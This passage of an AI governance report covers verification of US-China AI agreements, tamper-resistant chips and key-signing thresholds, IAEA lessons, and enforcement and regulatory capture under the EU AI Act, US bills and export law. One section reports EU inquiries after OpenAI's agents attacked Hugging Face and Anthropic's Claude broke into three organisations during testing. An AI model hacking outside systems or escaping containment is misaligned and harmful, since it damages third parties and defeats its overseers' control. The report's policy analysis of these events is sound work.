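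So far the network's members have shared methods more than power. The network kept the models in its 2025 exercise anonymous, so no developer had to answer for a poor result. The United States was not among the listed participants. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, said in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Under a stronger arrangement, two or more institutes would test the same named model before release, each with some private questions, and publish any disagreement. A developer would then have to win over more than one government to get a false clean result.

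Extending joint tests to China would be harder. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has no single counterpart to CAISI, because several ministries and agencies share the work. CAISI's annual budget is only about $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for AISI.

### Verifying an agreement between rivals

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the channel and the accompanying dialogue have no means of verification or enforcement. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to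 keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

Better verification might help the United States and China agree on more. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that such verification could let each country pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping them.

Suppose the two countries agreed not to deploy any powerful model widely until it had passed tests for whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job of checking such a promise into two parts. One is to confirm that the declared models are the ones a state really trained and runs, and that they pass the tests. The other is to confirm that the state has declared everything, which means accounting for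 all the work in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | What exists | Main gap or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Some chips can start up securely and encrypt their work | Rivals may not trust the chip's maker; insecure chips may need replacing |
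| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Mature networking technology | Nobody can yet prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work, while trusted chips repeat samples of it | Ordinary power meters | Tests to spot faked code and data; tamper-proof server cases |
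| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already in use | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once fully built, to be able to verify the agreement on its own. Using several together makes detecting a violation much more likely if they fail independently. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent, with three layers and 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98 per cent, with six. But the three layers that governments could use soonest all depend on people. A state that keeps a secret project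 small and chooses loyal staff weakens all three at once, so their combined chance of detection would be lower than 88 per cent.

#### A data centre that belongs to neither side

Inspectors who could read a rival's code and model weights would learn its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way around this:

1. Both states inspect the hardware in each declared data centre and then monitor it continuously.
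2. As the chips work, the hardware produces "commitments", short strings that identify a piece of data without revealing it.
3. The two states build and guard a separate, neutral data centre together.
4. The state under inspection later sends its real models, code and data there. Computers check them against the earlier commitments, so the state can't substitute a cleaner version.
5. The other state's tests run on that material inside the neutral centre. Only the results come out.

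The tests stay secret too, since a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge. But a secret test could be an attempt to steal data disguised as a safety test, so Harack and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to show that a private test does only what its owner claims.

Parts of this scheme already work. For the first step, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates jointly monitoring data-centre entrances for chips going in or out as highly feasible within two years. The START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had detailed rules for similar monitoring. In a small demonstration, the non-profit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them revealing that data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) says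 governments and companies could use this method at scale today, at least for commercial models. But it relies on the secure enclaves in current chips, which Harack warns were not designed to resist a determined attack by a great power.

The two groups of researchers differ on how much they would trust people. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and interviews as full layers. Harack and colleagues consider personnel too unreliable for an agreement to depend on, though useful as a second check. They also think that governments could design and install new devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. That seems optimistic, given that the software to interpret the data doesn't exist yet. On the overall timetable they are more cautious. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and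 that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then. (Brundage contributed to both papers, so their shared optimism about the long run is not entirely independent.)

### Chips that enforce agreed rules

Inspectors can only report a violation, often after it has happened. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could prevent some violations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. The first is a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in or out. The second is a sealed case around the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open the case, it erases the secret keys that the chip uses to sign its reports. The case could also destroy the chip, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled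 Guarantees* (2025) recommends where other parties rely on what the chip will do in future.

The simplest use is verification. The owner can prove a fact such as "we trained this model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP" without revealing the exact figure, and can refuse to prove anything. In a stricter version, the processor also enforces rules. It might stop a training run above an agreed size unless the model had passed certain tests. It couldn't enforce some rules, such as those that depend on what somebody does with a chemistry answer after reading it.

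Nobody has built a complete flexHEG, and its inventors accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. Rival states would also need to trust the factory. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two blocs could each make a guarantee processor, and that a device could lock down if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, and a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, they would find at least one with this probability:

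1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the saboteur had altered only 100, the probability would be about 10 per cent. That may be enough to enforce a rule against large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It would protect model weights much less well, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy them.

### Four signatures out of five

Whoever can update the rules on these chips has great power over everyone who uses them. A flexHEG could require several parties to sign a new rule with their cryptographic keys before accepting it. For example, the United States, China, the EU, India and a group of smaller states might hold one key each, with four signatures needed for a change. Four captured parties could then force through any change, even an abusive one, while two could block even an urgent change because only three signatures would be left.

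If *k* of *n* parties must sign, *k* can force a change and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. (Aarne and Petrie give the second number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If four of five parties must sign, for example, four can still do so when the fifth refuses.) The table shows the results for five parties. The last two columns assume that each party has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under the influence of someone who wants to misuse its key.

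| Signatures needed | Captured parties that can force a change | Captured parties that can block one | Chance of enough to force | Chance of enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

If five parties act independently, requiring four signatures instead of three makes abuse almost 20 times less likely but deadlock nearly 10 times more likely. Real governments don't act independently, and three close allies would need to persuade or bribe only one more party. Major powers would therefore probably insist on a veto, and the design that Aarne and Petrie consider simplest requires every major party to sign. New rules could then be no stricter than the most lenient of them would accept.

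Deadlock would be especially dangerous because the rules expire. Each update would last perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep running an old version, and a chip without a valid update would lock itself. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could then shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign the next update.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the current rules than to change them. In the five-party example, a change might need four signatures and an extension three. Two captured parties could still block changes to the rules, but they couldn't switch off the chips by refusing an extension. The remaining danger is that three parties might publicly agree to a stricter update, then secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres. The chips could also be designed to always allow some basic computing,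 such as work on small clusters or with models already approved as safe, so that a hospital's software would keep running even if the arrangement broke down completely.

The list of key holders needs the strongest protection. If four signatures were enough to change it, four parties could expel the fifth and then rewrite everything else. Requiring all five would prevent that, but the others would then be unable to remove a captured party without its consent. Since neither option is safe, the parties should settle this question before they make any chips.

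### What nuclear inspectors missed

The closest precedent is the nuclear safeguards system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the agency answers to a board of 35 governments.

Until the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what countries had declared. At Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, inspectors regularly counted the declared nuclear fuel and found it in place. Elsewhere in the complex, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

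The main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, enrichment research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other buildings on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take dust samples that may reveal traces of enriched uranium. The agency also used more satellite images and information from national intelligence services. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

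An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would repeat the original mistake. An inspector might find every registered chip in one hall while an undeclared cluster trained a model next door. A treaty should therefore also cover chip factories, packaging plants and large electricity connections, and let inspectors visit undeclared buildings at short notice from the start. Those powers would be much harder to win later without a scandal like the one in Iraq.

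Intelligence services would help, though states don't always share what they know in time. Israel bombed a suspected secret reactor in Syria in 2007, and the United States gave the IAEA its evidence only the following year, when little was left to inspect.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one for use with AI. Some should transfer well, such as seals, which show that someone has opened a container but don't prevent it. Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet the same standard, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. Dust sampling has no good equivalent, because enriched uranium can leave traces for years, whereas a training run may leave none once its operator has erased the logs. AI inspectors therefore have a stronger reason than nuclear inspectors to be present during the work.

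### Secrets, sovereignty and missing chips

A government might reasonably object to letting rivals decide what its own computers can do. The objection is strong for chips that enforce rules, because a mistake or a betrayal could disable a country's AI industry. It is weaker for hardware that only verifies compliance, because the owner can refuse to provide verification, and the other states can then draw their own conclusions or leave the agreement.

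Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably also be more stable than one based on enforced rules, because other states could respond as soon as they detected cheating. Under enforced rules, they might first have to find a way to unlock their own chips. Under fairly favorable assumptions, Aarne and Petrie estimate that a perceived risk of catastrophe of about 10 per cent could be enough to keep two rivals in an agreement.

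A government might value today's balance of power at 1, winning the AI race at 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe at zero. If the first state to cheat has a 75 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, which is more than the current balance is worth. Cheating becomes worth less than the current balance once the renewed race carries a risk of catastrophe of just over 11 per cent. If the government values winning at 3, that risk has to exceed 55 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much each government wants to win, which monitoring chips cannot reveal.

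Espionage is a more practical worry. Inspectors might map a data centre for a later attack, and armies won't want foreigners in buildings where they run military AI. The neutral data centre reduces how much inspectors need to see. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment. For military computing, they suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the army moved them to a secret location, though this is still only an idea.

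Undeclared chips are the hardest problem. If China declared nine-tenths of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate and kept the other 66,000 in one hidden data centre, those 66,000 could complete the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 53 days at the effective speed assumed earlier. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' and governments' records, but smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from those records. Inspectors would have to rely on intelligence, electricity use and heat to find them. Chinese officials would have the same doubts about chips in American military sites.

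The hardware is also immature. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. Governments therefore have good reason not to sign a treaty that depends on flexHEGs, but inspections, joint guards at data-centre entrances and protection for whistleblowers don't need new chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks built to enforce export controls could later support international agreements, and governments would learn from smugglers' attempts to evade those checks.

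### Losing the option by waiting

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments that see no need for a treaty today may be too late if they wait until the dangers are clearer.

The argument is that training a model is easier to monitor than running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a few places that inspectors can find, but a handful of chips can run the finished model. Its weights might fill only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a state could never prove that it had deleted every copy. Enforcing a treaty made after someone has trained a dangerous model would therefore mean monitoring small clusters everywhere, instead of the large data centres that an earlier treaty would cover.

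Better training methods also shrink the data centres that inspectors need to find. The estimate used earlier was that the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, but Barnett cites others as high as 60-fold. After two years at the threefold rate, training a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 11,000 H100s running for a month, which would be difficult to hide. At the 60-fold rate, it would take about 27.

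Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Readers who think such a halt is unnecessary will worry less about losing the option. Barnett partly acknowledges a weakness in the argument. Nobody knows when the point of no return will come, so a government could use the same reasoning to justify almost any restriction at any time. Controls it built early might also outlast the danger and end up serving whoever ran them.

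Some of these losses can be reversed, however. Barnett rates a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. This suggests starting with chip records, since a government can delete a registry it no longer wants but may never find chips it failed to record. A shared registry of new chips and a small neutral data centre for trial inspections would cost little and give no one the power to switch off another country's computers. Deploying chips that enforce rules can wait until rival states have tried to break the chips' security and agreed on who holds the keys.

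## Enforcing the rules and keeping regulators independent

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's engineers worked with a new model for three weeks before the safety team signed off, which the company's published framework forbids. The auditor can't fine the company, so someone with legal authority has to receive the finding, obtain any missing evidence, decide that the company broke a rule, and then make it pay a penalty or stop the practice. The case can fail at any of these steps.

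### From a finding to a consequence

The EU's AI Act has the most complete procedure. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, the AI Office starts with a formal request for information, which must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. In this example, it might ask for access logs and the signed safety report. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request.

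Before fining a company, the European Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission's *Article 101* allows the EU's Court of Justice to cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

American states have a shorter procedure, in which the attorney general investigates and sues and a judge decides. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty but not court orders that change how a company behaves. That is probably one reason California sued OpenAI under older laws, which do allow such orders.

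| Law | Who acts | What they can obtain | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Documents and testimony in an investigation | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | Documents and testimony in an investigation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | Redacted audit reports; more in an investigation | A civil penalty, for large developers only |
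| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, answers, and access to the model for testing | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill), ordinary duties | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | Incident reports; for the largest developers, full assessment reports | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill), emergency orders | Secretary of Commerce; US attorney general in court | The same reports, and urgent referrals from assessors | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison if willful |
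| US export law | BIS; Justice Department for crimes | Records and testimony by subpoena; inspections abroad, with local cooperation | Twice the value of the transaction; 20 years in prison if willful |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in under 11 minutes. As a share of its yearly revenue, California's maximum for one violation is:

$1 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.002%

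The EU's maximum for the same company is 3 per cent, or $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million, or 0.73 per cent of revenue. The company would have to break the law for more than four years before the penalties reached the EU's maximum.

A small fine can still matter, because a public finding damages a company's reputation and helps others sue it. But if a new model raised this company's revenue by 1 per cent, each week of earlier release would be worth about $9.6 million, nearly ten times California's maximum fine for one violation, so a company that thought only about money would release early and pay the fine.

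### Stopping a model in an emergency

A fine does little good if the danger is immediate. The FRONTIER Act would therefore let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including its development and its use inside the company. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. A licensed assessor that finds such a risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
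2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to decide.
4. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

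The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't evade the order by renaming the model.

The legal threshold is lower than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. On a literal reading, the Secretary would have to show that a risk exists today, but not that a disaster is near. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but may overrule that official, and can also choose the officer who runs the hearing. A cautious Secretary could use these powers well, but they would also let a vindictive one keep a favored company's rival off the market for weeks.

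The bill is not law. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The EU's first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. According to Mondaq, the requests went to two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. More than 30 other companies, which hadn't published summaries of their training data or talked to the Office informally, had to explain how they were complying.

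In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests, after a testing partner's mistake connected it to the internet. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

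KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, described the same position two days later. Nobody has found that either company broke the AI Act.

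#### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase was written for planned trials, and these agents escaped by accident. Some lawyers therefore think both incidents fall outside the Act.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The aim is sensible, but the legal argument is awkward because, if the duty to contain a model begins only when it escapes, the company had no duty while it could still have prevented the escape.

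A better argument rests on Article 55, which requires developers in the Act's stricter tier to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to show that Article 55 covers models the company hasn't released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may fall under the Act, and notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

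OpenAI could also object that its agents attacked in July, before the Commission could impose fines. But its answers to the Commission came later, and the Commission can fine a company separately for supplying incomplete or misleading information. That case may be easier to prove.

If the courts accept the broad exemption, the EU would have much the same gap as California, where the Hugging Face attack apparently didn't count as a reportable incident. Developers' most capable models are often unreleased, so legislators should close the gap however the courts rule.

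### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of whether an audit requirement works once officials have to enforce it. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

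For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent).

These figures don't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't qualify, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

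The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

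The main problem was probably the law's reliance on complaints from job candidates, rather than its low fines. A candidate whose employer posts no notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected the application, and so no reason to complain. Although each fine is low, every day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe more than $500,000.

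Frontier AI laws apply to fewer companies, which makes enforcement easier, but they share the first problem when a developer's own compute figures determine whether the law covers it. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring large developers to file a yearly statement with the Under Secretary, who would publish a list of those that had filed. Journalists and rivals could ask why a well-known developer was missing from the list. Large developers that didn't file would owe $10,000 a day.

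### The export agency's budget

BIS has stronger penalties than the states but too few staff to use them widely. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) puts BIS's budget at $191 million. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly ordered servers worth 13 times that amount. A single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, and would have had to monitor that company along with every other buyer in the region.

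The law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. Suppose a reseller earns $20 million by diverting a $100 million shipment. The maximum penalty is $200 million, so the crime stops paying once the chance of a full penalty exceeds 10 per cent. If BIS usually settled for a tenth of the maximum, the reseller would break even if it were certain to be caught. (Prison or a ban on buying American goods would of course add to the cost.)

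BIS rarely imposes penalties near those maximums. By Grunewald's figures, civil and criminal export penalties since 1996 have totaled a median of $13 million a year, adjusted for inflation, although the total reached hundreds of millions in a few years. One reason is that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew about the violation, which gives sellers a reason not to ask too many questions.

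Outsiders have found some of the largest violations. TechInsights, a private research firm, took apart a Huawei processor containing a chip made by TSMC, and TSMC told the US government only after hearing from the firm. By then TSMC had shipped millions of the chips. More inspectors and a better supply of tips would both help BIS.

### How regulators lose their independence

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few companies each have a lot at stake while the public's losses are spread across many people. In both frontier AI and advanced chips, a few companies have a lot at stake.

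A regulator may first come to depend on the companies for facts. When the European Commission wanted to know how many of these incidents there had been, it had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic. Its officials can threaten a fine for a false answer, but they need other evidence to detect one. The EU has tried to create other sources. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a panel of 60 independent experts, and tools for complaints and whistleblowing. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build products on someone else's model can also report its developer. These companies may notice technical failures that officials miss, but one that depends on a model for its business will hesitate to report the supplier.

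Staff moving between AI companies and government creates a similar problem. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and it would have been much weaker without such people. The risk is greater when officials leave to join AI companies, as it is when auditors join companies they have audited. Cooling-off periods would help here too, but governments would have to pay more to hire people who accept them.

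#### Rules that suit the companies already there

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for slower AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes Donald Trump asking in reply when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. At least one market leader has supported less threatening regulation. In 2009 Philip Morris backed federal regulation of tobacco while its smaller rivals opposed it, partly because limits on advertising and new products would burden the market leader less. AI companies may sincerely fear their own technology and still prefer rules that challengers would struggle to meet.

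The laws described so far mostly avoid this, because their revenue thresholds exempt small developers from the full duties. The EU's maximum fine is a partial exception. It is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to any company with revenue below €500 million. A developer with €100 million a year could in theory lose 15 per cent of its revenue, though the Commission's duty to keep fines proportionate should prevent this in practice.

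#### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia has openly opposed several export bills. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before anyone could sell them to China. Eastland reports that the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Jensen Huang at the hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Banks also said that Huang had called the act "detrimental" to the United States. Huang, who had made the remark to reporters a year earlier, replied that he didn't remember it and didn't know the details of the act.

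The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* cites a report that Nvidia also lobbied against limits on Chinese companies' use of its chips in data centres abroad. Huang argues that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market, and some people who own no Nvidia shares agree.

Lobbying isn't regulatory capture if officials also hear the other side and decide for themselves. In 2026 congressional leaders approved three chip measures for the defence bill despite Nvidia's opposition, and the White House added limits on overseas data centres to one of them. The 2026 lobbying campaign apparently failed where the 2025 one had worked, but the change came after weeks of scandal, and a system that resists an industry only during a scandal isn't very independent.

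#### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company in one of the two largest alleged smuggling cases, is a major Nvidia customer. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nvidia said in 2025 that its inquiries had found no reason to think Megaspeed had diverted chips, and Megaspeed has denied breaking export rules. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it controlled American goods.

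The handover proves little by itself, because Commerce agents routinely pass suspected crimes to prosecutors. A company's lawyers may also contact investigators for good reasons, such as providing records. The order of events is suspicious, but the public can't see what the lawyers asked for or what the agents still planned to do. The listing came about a year after the handover but less than four weeks after the New York Times put the case on its front pages. That may be a coincidence, or the department may have been waiting for the prosecutors. A dated log of contacts between the company and the agency would answer many of these questions, and Congress could require BIS to keep one.

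#### The undisclosed testing framework

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

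In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as its test questions and any dangerous weaknesses it finds. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for delaying a model, or to a list of which models officials reviewed and how long they took.

Without these facts, nobody outside can tell whether two companies with similar models got the same treatment. The companies have little reason to complain, since they will need the same officials' goodwill for their next release. Officials could let through a friendly company's dangerous model or hold up a critic's safe one, and the public would not find out in either case. Early access to models is still worth having, but it would be more trustworthy if a law set the criteria and somebody outside the administration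 could check the decisions.

The FRONTIER Act would help a little. Its emergency procedure would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could go to court if officials used another route. But the clause applies only if that risk is the government's stated or provable reason, so an official who cited ordinary export policy might avoid it.

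### Making capture harder

#### Several enforcers

If one regulator stops enforcing the rules strictly, another can still act. California was able to sue OpenAI without asking the federal government, and the EU opened its inquiries despite Trump's complaints that its technology laws target American companies. A developer may have to explain one incident to several authorities with different deadlines, but large developers such as OpenAI can manage the extra work.

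The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in, receive incident reports and sue for federal penalties. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal government friendly to the defendant could therefore block the states' cases by filing a weak case and settling it cheaply on binding terms. Congress could prevent this by letting states object to a settlement before a judge approves it.

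#### Published decisions

Publication lets outsiders compare cases. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that, by 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. According to Lau and colleagues, the buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with half as many. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The chips had not shipped in May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. The public learned about the approvals six months late, and only because the chairman chose to release the records.

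The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final emergency orders, renewals and decisions to lift them, with redactions. Provisional orders would go only to the company and, within three days, to Congress. A provisional order that lapsed after 45 days might therefore never become public. The Secretary should have to publish these orders too once they end, because pressure that never leads to a final order is most open to abuse.

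#### Court review

Courts do more to protect companies from an overbearing regulator than to protect the public from one that does too little. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal court in Washington could overturn a final emergency order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The court couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. That seems a fair trade-off if the danger is real, because a developer could otherwise keep running a suspended model during litigation.

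A captured regulator usually does harm by failing to act. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, US courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. If the Bureau of Industry and Security drops a case, there is normally no order to appeal.

Court review also takes time. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine's cancellation in 2024. At the current pace of AI development, a ruling 15 years later would concern an obsolete model.

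#### Rewards for people who report smuggling

In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of any penalty their information led to and promise them confidentiality and protection from retaliation. The bill is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, that has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. In one case, three people shared $83 million for reporting the brokerage Merrill Lynch, which paid a $415 million settlement.

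Whistleblower rewards could be very large. In the Super Micro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks. If BIS imposed the maximum penalty for those servers, it would collect $1.02 billion, and a whistleblower would receive between $102 million and $306 million. Real penalties are usually much lower, but a warehouse worker who noticed thousands of dummy servers would still have had a strong reason to report them.

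Grunewald considers several objections. People might stage a violation to claim a reward, but together they would lose money, because the penalty is always larger than the reward. Employees might also exaggerate or bypass their company's compliance team, which the SEC discourages by taking statements under oath, barring people who file frivolous reports, and rewarding those who raise the problem internally first. Penalties would pay for the programme's staff, and BIS already collects enough in a typical year to start it.

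The hardest objection to whistleblower rewards is that many smugglers are small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia with no assets in the United States. If BIS can't collect a penalty, the whistleblower gets nothing. Congress could authorize a modest fixed reward from the fund for information that leads to recovered chips or an Entity List decision, even if BIS collects no penalty.

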